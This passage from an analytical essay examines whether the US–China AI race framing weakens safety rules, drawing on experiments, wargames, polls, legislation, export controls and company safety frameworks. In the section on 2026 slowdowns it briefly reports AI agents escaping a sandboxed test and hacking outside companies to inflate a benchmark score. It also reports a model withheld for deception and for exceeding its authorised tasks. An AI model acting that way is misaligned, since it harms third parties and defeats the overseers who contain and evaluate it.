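They found little sign of either. When respondents in an earlier experiment described the imaginary country in their own words, none mentioned skin colour, and fewer than one in twenty used a geographic or ethnic term. In their critics' experiments, people were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country, and they were still reluctant to attack a democracy when told its racial make-up. An older study found that people guess "white" more often for democracies when asked directly, but the question itself may have prompted the idea.

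The effect of regime type seems real, and Tomz and Weeks cite similar results from a wide range of countries. But these experiments probably overstate what a speech about China could do, because they gave people new information about an unnamed country. Americans already know that China is not a democracy, so a politician who repeats it gives them no new information.

### Role-playing the race

Unlike surveys, which ask for a single answer, role-playing exercises let people react to one another for several hours. In the best-documented exercise on AI races, Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced AI in the game transforms society as deeply as farming or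 the steam engine did, and whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Teams tended to form national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. When players portrayed Chinese or American leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game. The negotiations usually failed to satisfy both governments, and when teams did hastily draft an agreement, someone often broke it.

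In some games, two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, the US government did not intervene, and China responded with an attack. A race between American companies can therefore frighten China even if the US government says nothing about autocracy.

The facilitators themselves came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments. Colby and Kaplan's offer to live with a China governed by the CCP would be part of such an agreement.

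These mechanisms are plausible, but the games can't show how often they would operate in the real world. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments often fell behind. Most players came from groups interested in AI, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

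The facilitators also did not randomly vary what players heard about the rival's political system. Even if they had, 43 games would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If a military attack happened in half the games with one briefing, it would have to happen in more than 90 per cent of games with the other for researchers to reliably detect the difference.

### What polls show

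Opinion polls can show what people think about racing China, but not whether the race framing caused those views. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. It also notes that in early 2025 they downloaded the chat app of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, more than any other app on both Apple's and Google's stores.

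Pew Research Center also found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI than said the US was, although many were unsure. In some of the formal models, a country that believes it is behind may take safety risks to catch up.

Yet when pollsters make people choose between AI safety and beating China, most tend to choose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. An earlier poll reported by TIME found a large majority sceptical of racing China without regulation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking, though a coalition of creative workers who want protection from AI paid for that poll. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from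 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that most of 1,007 likely voters favoured safety measures over either a ban or no regulation.

These results are compatible, since a person can want America to lead and still want strict rules. In the 2018 experiment, people's answers about investing in military AI and cooperating with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). The polls suggest that most Americans still want safety rules after years of race framing, though support might have been higher without it. If the framing weakens those rules, it probably does so by influencing officials and companies, or by giving them an excuse, not because voters demand it.

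### From survey respondents to governments

Leaders may react differently from the public. They have intelligence reports and advisers, so a slogan may influence them less. But they also have to act on their fears, and an official who has spent a career preparing for conflict with China may need little persuading.

The effect of a single message is also a poor measure of the effect of years of rhetoric. If reading one paragraph has no effect, the framing may be harmless, or people may have already absorbed it so thoroughly that one more paragraph adds nothing. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations with an experiment, because they have no control group of Americans who have never heard of a race with China.

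The biggest gap in the evidence is in China, although surveys there are possible. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine places, including China, about military AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. For *Survey*, a 2024 article in the journal *China Brief*, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whom may go on to work in government or AI. About 61 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the US cooperated.

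These surveys describe Chinese attitudes but don't show how American rhetoric affects them. To test this, researchers could give some Chinese readers an American official's case for chip controls, and give others the same text with an added passage about defeating autocracy. But it would be easier to recruit students and ordinary citizens for this experiment than the few people who decide how fast China builds AI.

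## The American record: who invokes China, and against which safety rules

Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that mentioning China is a well-known way to get a policy through in Washington: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Companies have invoked China in many policy arguments since 2017, with mixed results.

### Before anyone proposed AI safety rules

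American companies noticed China's 2017 AI plan at once. That year, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of public dollars so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation the following year. Senators had summoned the Facebook founder because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of users. He warned them that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed a breakup. Two years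 earlier, Facebook was courting the Chinese government, and Zuckerberg went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the same argument in fights over antitrust and privacy and in requests for public money, none of which were about AI safety. Companies that dislike a rule evidently mention China whatever the rule is for, so the same companies would probably have opposed safety rules anyway.

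Warnings about China worked better as a way to ask for money. According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned in 2021 that America would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted. The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned Washington about China, won large defence contracts.

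### What studies of the rhetoric can show

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, is a history of the race narrative in American politics. Lu's article in Transformer sets out much of it. The paper collects advertisements, testimony and submissions, and compares what speakers said about China with what they were asking for. Its main finding is that very different groups used the same story. Defence companies used it to get contracts, people worried about AGI used it to get chip controls, and investors used it to fight safety bills. The article allows that some of them sincerely believed it.

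This record shows who said what and what they stood to gain. It doesn't show whether lawmakers would have decided differently without the argument about China, because it includes only cases where people mentioned China. Estimating the effect would require a comparison with similar bills whose opponents never mentioned China.

Abiri goes further and argues that tying AI to national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The Regulation Sacrifice, in his account, values every extra month of speed above any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve, and it depends on three assumptions:

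- Deregulation produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down a lot. He replies that good rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- Racing without safeguards makes the country safer on balance. He replies that it would leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, put biological weapons within many more people's reach in the medium term, and in the long term lead companies to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

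The second reply matters most here, because if safety rules barely slow development, even someone desperate to beat China has no reason to oppose them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, hostility does little harm when skimping on safety gives little advantage. But Abiri's evidence comes largely from other industries. A car maker that had to redesign an exhaust system didn't permanently lose its market. Many people in the AI debate fear that a delay of a few months could leave a country permanently behind, and a study of exhaust rules won't persuade them otherwise, even if they are wrong.

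Abiri also miscounts some statements as calls for deregulation. Amodei warned in his 2023 Senate testimony that pausing would hand power to America's adversaries, and Abiri says the testimony encourages acceleration rather than regulation. But Amodei also used it to ask for mandatory testing and audits. Leaders of both parties say America must beat China, but Democrats often add that good guardrails would help it do so.

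Counting words has not settled much either. CSET followed the provisional study described earlier with *Contending Frames* (2021), which compared competition language with talk of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. It predates ChatGPT and the first bills on advanced models. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, but that count can't show whether the mentions influenced anyone there. A more useful study would record whether each submission on a safety bill cited China, then check whether lawmakers changed the clauses attacked by those that did.

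Other scholars have asked why the story appeals to people. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, attributes the narrative largely to officials and commentators who see AI as a key to security and ideological competition, and puts less weight on companies than Transformer does. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) connects American talk of an AI arms race with the "clash of civilizations" and old racial fears of China. If McInerney is right, some of the hostility is toward the Chinese as a people, and no change in Beijing's conduct would remove it. That would matter more for how threatened China feels than for the fights over safety rules, where opponents mostly talk about losing a lead.

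*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker in the hearings also warned senators against copying China's heavy, state-driven regulation, an argument the race story doesn't predict. So opponents of regulation have argued both that rules would let a less restricted China win and that rules would mean copying China. These arguments are hard to reconcile, which suggests that some speakers had decided to oppose regulation before choosing an argument about China.

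### California and New York

The first serious test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued a developer whose model did great harm. The AI Now Institute calls the bill narrow and notes that much of the industry fought it as hard as possible after telling Washington that they welcomed regulation.

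The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This argument replaces the danger the bill was meant to address with a different one, which a safety test would not help prevent.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how dangerous their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The veto message didn't mention China. Newsom may have had reasons he didn't state, but most of the companies the bill would have covered were in California and several of them opposed it, which was reason enough to hesitate. The bill's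 opponents cited China, but there is little sign that this argument decided the result.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. Opponents had cited the race with China against state laws throughout that year, but the argument did not stop these two.

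Both laws are weaker than legislators first wanted, though. SB 53 does not require audits, and Hochul's negotiators removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fear of China may have contributed, but so may lobbying over cost, legal liability and differences between states, and the final texts don't show which of these arguments weakened them.

Anthropic, the company that argues most insistently that democracies must lead in AI, publicly endorsed SB 53, a rule most of its competitors did not want.

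### OpenAI's requests and the Action Plan

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety-test results with the government. The White House said the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. The Republican platform had promised the revocation six months earlier, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. On the day Trump revoked it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. The release gave the administration a better reason for a decision it had already made, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved that the revocation was right.

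That March, companies sent the White House their advice on a national AI plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI invoked China in all its proposals, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government, and looser copyright limits on training data. It also offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government and asked for relief from state laws, which it said could undermine national security. Google asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri quotes these requests as evidence of the Regulation Sacrifice, but he also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed giving federal agencies the ability to assess any powerful AI system rapidly. The companies justified this safety measure in the same language.

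America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened with the race for global dominance. It gave the industry much of what it wanted, including fewer federal rules, faster permits and more government purchases, but not the copyright exemption OpenAI had sought. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out federal money. The plan also recommended more research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

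The loss of any particular rule is hard to attribute to the plan's language, since the administration had wanted lighter regulation from its first day. The framing probably made the plan easier to defend. It may also have protected some of the safety measures, because a Republican official could support them as a defence against foreign enemies without sounding like Biden.

### The attempt to override state laws

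In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Abiri reports that supporters said America would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. That month Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its head warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

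The Senate removed the sweeping ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1, although the president's party controlled both chambers and the ban's supporters had put China at the centre of their case. Conditions were never more favourable to that argument. Republicans who wanted to protect children, musicians or their own states' powers were unwilling to give up those protections for the sake of a race. Amodei also opposed the ban, in the *New York Times*.

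Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that had them. The order presented state regulation as an obstacle to winning the race. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can deter states from passing new ones. Any such effect would be very hard to detect, because it would consist of bills that legislators never introduced.

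The industry's political committees could have a similar effect. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two more committees. Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Hochul signed the act the following month. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

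If these committees do frighten legislators away from safety bills, arguments about China are only part of the reason. A legislator facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising has a reason to back down whether the ads are about China, jobs or something else.

### Chip controls

Export controls are the clearest case in which fear of China changed policy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the controls of October 2022 "a decisive shift", because they aimed directly at the computing power behind advanced AI. The Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024. American chip companies lost a large market as a result, so the controls don't fit the usual suspicion that China is a pretext for corporate profit. According to Transformer, some of the officials behind the controls had worked on the risks of advanced AI, and a belief spread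 in the administration that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

Some American officials evidently wanted to beat China without dropping safety rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who came away from private conversations with Biden's senior officials believing that keeping China from getting ahead was all that mattered to them. Yet the same administration had imposed the safety-test reporting requirement that Trump later revoked.

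The second Trump administration still described AI as a race with China, but it changed the policy on chip exports. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which makes selling chips to China seem like part of winning. Nvidia, which makes the best AI chips, agreed and called the export controls misguided. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Six months earlier, the Action Plan had recommended stricter enforcement of the controls.

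Supporters of the controls were appalled, and they also invoked the race with China. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He concludes that computing power is China's main chokepoint and that America's advantage will last only if American policy protects it. In April the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*), where the chairman called chip smuggling a pervasive threat.

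Both sides wanted America to win the race but disagreed about its most important policy, the controls on chip exports to China. Their interests partly explain this, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them. They also disagreed about how close AGI is. If it is close, delaying China by a year could matter enormously. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and if he is right, America gains much less by holding chips back. A speaker in a Brookings discussion of the AI race said that in America the race looks more like a way to justify policies already chosen than the motive for most of them. The reversal on chip controls fits that description better than the original controls do.

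### The White House in 2026

In 2026 the government began to worry about what American models could do. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a sharp change of course. But the reviews were voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A CNBC reporter quoted in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) thought the order slightly weaker than expected.

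The same month, the administration banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the administration relied on export control law, which the government had mostly used against China, because there was no AI safety law to use. By the end of June, some technology companies missed Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The government talked constantly about beating China, but the race did not prevent officials from stopping one of America's leading developers from offering its best models when they believed in a specific danger.

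The calls for a slowdown that September were a harder test because they reversed the usual roles. Until then, critics could say that companies used China to avoid rules they disliked. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12. This time the president cited China to argue against slowing down.

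Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said people were warning about things that wouldn't happen. A day later he called the fears "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in front of a conference audience. Sacks, who had by then left his post, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors. He added that companies could slow down without anyone's permission and had good reason to, since they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

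On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down the idea of working with Beijing on AI safety.

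Relations between Washington and the companies then worsened. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) said that the AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, around the start of December. Amodei's version would let the government block dangerous training or releases, and Sacks again called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

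Fear of China was probably not the decisive reason Trump kept the rules voluntary. He didn't believe in the danger, and someone who thinks a risk is imaginary won't give up anything to reduce it, whether or not he has a rival. He also liked the growth and stock market gains from AI. In the formal models, a low estimate of the harm from disaster has the same effect as hatred of the rival, and Trump's remarks contain much more doubt about the harm than hatred of China.

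Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is a better candidate. Johnson said AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", but that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. Someone who holds both beliefs has to weigh one danger against the other, and how much they fear China could decide whether they support a safety law. Such a law would need votes from many legislators like this. If the framing prevents one from passing, it will be by persuading legislators who already accept that AI is dangerous, and their public statements will look much like Johnson's.

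Neither Trump nor Johnson mentioned autocracy in these remarks. The campaign against SB 1047 and the case for overriding state laws didn't depend on it either, since an argument for lighter rules requires only that a rival be close behind. Vice President JD Vance did bring up political systems at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he warned against excessive regulation and against authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. OpenAI did the same a month later. But Anthropic, which talks about autocracy more than any other developer, opposed the ban on state laws, supported SB 53 and, at the end of 2026, was asking for the government to have the power to stop it. In Washington, the narrower democracy-versus-autocracy framing has so far been associated more with chip controls than with weaker safety rules.

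## Safety decisions inside AI companies: is China the reason?

A company can shorten its own safety tests without legislators' approval, so fear of China might weaken safety precautions inside companies even if it rarely decides legislative votes. Outsiders seldom see how executives choose a release date, so they have to rely on the companies' written safety policies, leaks, and the reasons executives gave when they slowed down in 2026.

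Competition does seem to reduce safety margins. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, which had once given testers several months with a new model, was giving some of them only days. Most of OpenAI's close competitors are American, but a Chinese company can also make it move faster. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was responding to a good product, much as he might have responded to one from Google, and he didn't mention autocracy.

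### What the safety frameworks allow

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they require for models that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities. It also has a clause about competitors. When OpenAI introduced this version, it said it may adjust its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Frontier developers build the most capable models.

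OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it appeared. The conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely, but if every company promises only to stay a little safer than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them.

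The clause applies to any developer, so either Google or DeepSeek could trigger it. But American companies are ahead, so when OpenAI finishes a model with a dangerous new ability, the only competitor likely to have already released something similar is another American company. A Chinese company is more likely to trigger the clause months later, when its models reach a level that American ones have passed. The clause also requires an actual release, so a worry that China might soon build something dangerous wouldn't trigger it.

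Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar provisions in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Neither framework singled out China or any other country. Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closer to doing so, giving the example of a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe as an emergency that might justify looser rules.

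Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun a new version of its framework. OpenAI was still using the old one on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

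### Why the companies slowed down in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident later alarmed Amodei. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

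A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as a request for help building the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary. SmarterX, which later counted more than 1,300 signatures, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signers.

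The request doesn't mention China, but an international effort that left China out would be of limited use. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI likewise said that "the world" might need to slow down at some point. Neither text committed any company to slowing down on its own.

In August, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and a more careful pace. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of what Astra could do. In September the company shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying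 within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These reasons concern the models themselves. OpenAI gave up a release even though none of its American or Chinese competitors had agreed to wait, which counts against the idea that a race always overrides a bad test result. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies' systems, so it also had customers, lawyers and regulators to worry about, and its behaviour that autumn may not be typical.

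Anthropic said that no incident prompted its own delay. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

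Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times treats the difference as a sign of investor pressure to release models that keep the company competitive. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its share price had briefly fallen below the offer price. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, so the two-week wait doesn't seem to have worried investors much.

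### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was taking over AI research, the forecasters expect it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If the wait were 60 to 90 days and applied to every improvement from January 2027, they estimate delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

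Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and adding in brackets that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead but a much smaller part of a 6 to 12 month lead. American competitors were therefore the main threat to Anthropic's position during the delay.

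### The case that China is an excuse

One view is that American companies are really racing each other, and that China mostly gives them a respectable reason to continue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of unrestrained technology companies competing for market share and investment. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

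Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in September that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. His answer is a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive and others copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to stay ahead of OpenAI even if China had no AI companies. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also leads other companies to race to superintelligence, and he considers the safety practices they copy far from adequate.

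Leaks from inside OpenAI also concern competition between companies. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its competitors run on. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* adds that it will be very difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to slow down.

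Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, calls the competing companies' support for Amodei's September proposal the first brake that the industry had pulled on its own. That support is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it looks, because even a company that cares only about market share can support a slowdown that binds all its competitors and so preserves its position. How a company acts before its competitors are bound is a better test, and so far Anthropic has adopted 14 of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

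If China were only an excuse, we would expect AI companies to drop it when it doesn't suit them. Opponents of rules that Anthropic supported argued that state regulation would hand China the lead, and Amodei rejected that argument. But we would expect the same from someone who sincerely fears China and thinks that publishing a safety plan takes almost no time.

### The case that China sets a ceiling

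On the other reading, American companies could agree to slow down, but only until China was about to catch up. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". These two limits, keeping commercial advantage and keeping the American lead, apply to different kinds of slowdown.

Suppose a leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it waits alone, it loses its lead after two months. If all the American companies wait together, they have up to nine months before a Chinese company catches up, assuming China's pace doesn't change. In this example, fear of China could explain why the whole industry refuses to wait two years, but not why a company acting alone refuses to wait three months.

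The delays of 2026 were all far below this ceiling, so they don't show whether it exists. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't show that the company would accept a year. Amodei's opposition to a pause suggests that it wouldn't, at least while Chinese development continued. That opposition rests partly on his fear of authoritarian states, so the democracy-versus-autocracy framing does affect how much time the company would allow for safety. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a ceiling of several months would matter a great deal, even though no company has reached it.

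In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also describe both kinds of pressure. They say that commercial competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, proposes slowing frontier AI development through collective action among the companies, government measures that change their incentives, and international collaboration. This order makes sense if domestic rivalry is a more immediate obstacle than China.

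### Evidence that would separate the two

Records of internal decisions would help most in answering this question. They could show, for example, that executives cut a test short because Google was about to launch a product, even if the company later told Congress that China was the reason. Anthropic has given some outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so they might learn such things. They would need to record why a deadline moved as well as whether the company kept its safety promises.

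Release dates could provide rougher evidence. Researchers could compare how much time American companies allowed for testing in the weeks after a strong Chinese model came out with how much they allowed after a strong American one. DeepSeek's R1 is an obvious case to include, but they would need more cases to establish a pattern.

Another test is what American companies do when their lead over China grows. If fear of China limits how far they will slow down, a longer lead should make them willing to slow down further. If they mainly fear one another, it should make little difference. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, thinks they have already become more willing to slow down. He suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to train their models on the outputs of American ones, and that the American companies are less worried about being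 caught up with because the Chinese companies have started to fall behind as a result. This would fit the China explanation, but the Hugging Face incident and much faster progress came in the same months, and either could have caused the new caution. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was calling an ordinary gap a pause.

A proposal by Pachocki could provide a cleaner test. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), asks frontier developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into smaller pieces than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to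 the limit than they are. The companies would have to correct for this difference before they could trust one another's numbers.

Suppose they do fix it, and the first limit would delay each American company by about two months while the best Chinese models are at least six months behind. If the companies still can't agree, fear of China will be a poor explanation. It will be a much better explanation if they accept that limit but refuse one that would delay them by a year.

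## Evidence from China: its aims and its reactions

Fear of China should limit an American slowdown only if Chinese developers would keep going while Americans waited. That depends on what they are trying to build and whether they have the chips to build it. Critics of the framing also have to show that American talk has affected those plans, since China might be racing for its own reasons, or might resent the talk and still not race.

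### What Chinese leaders say they want

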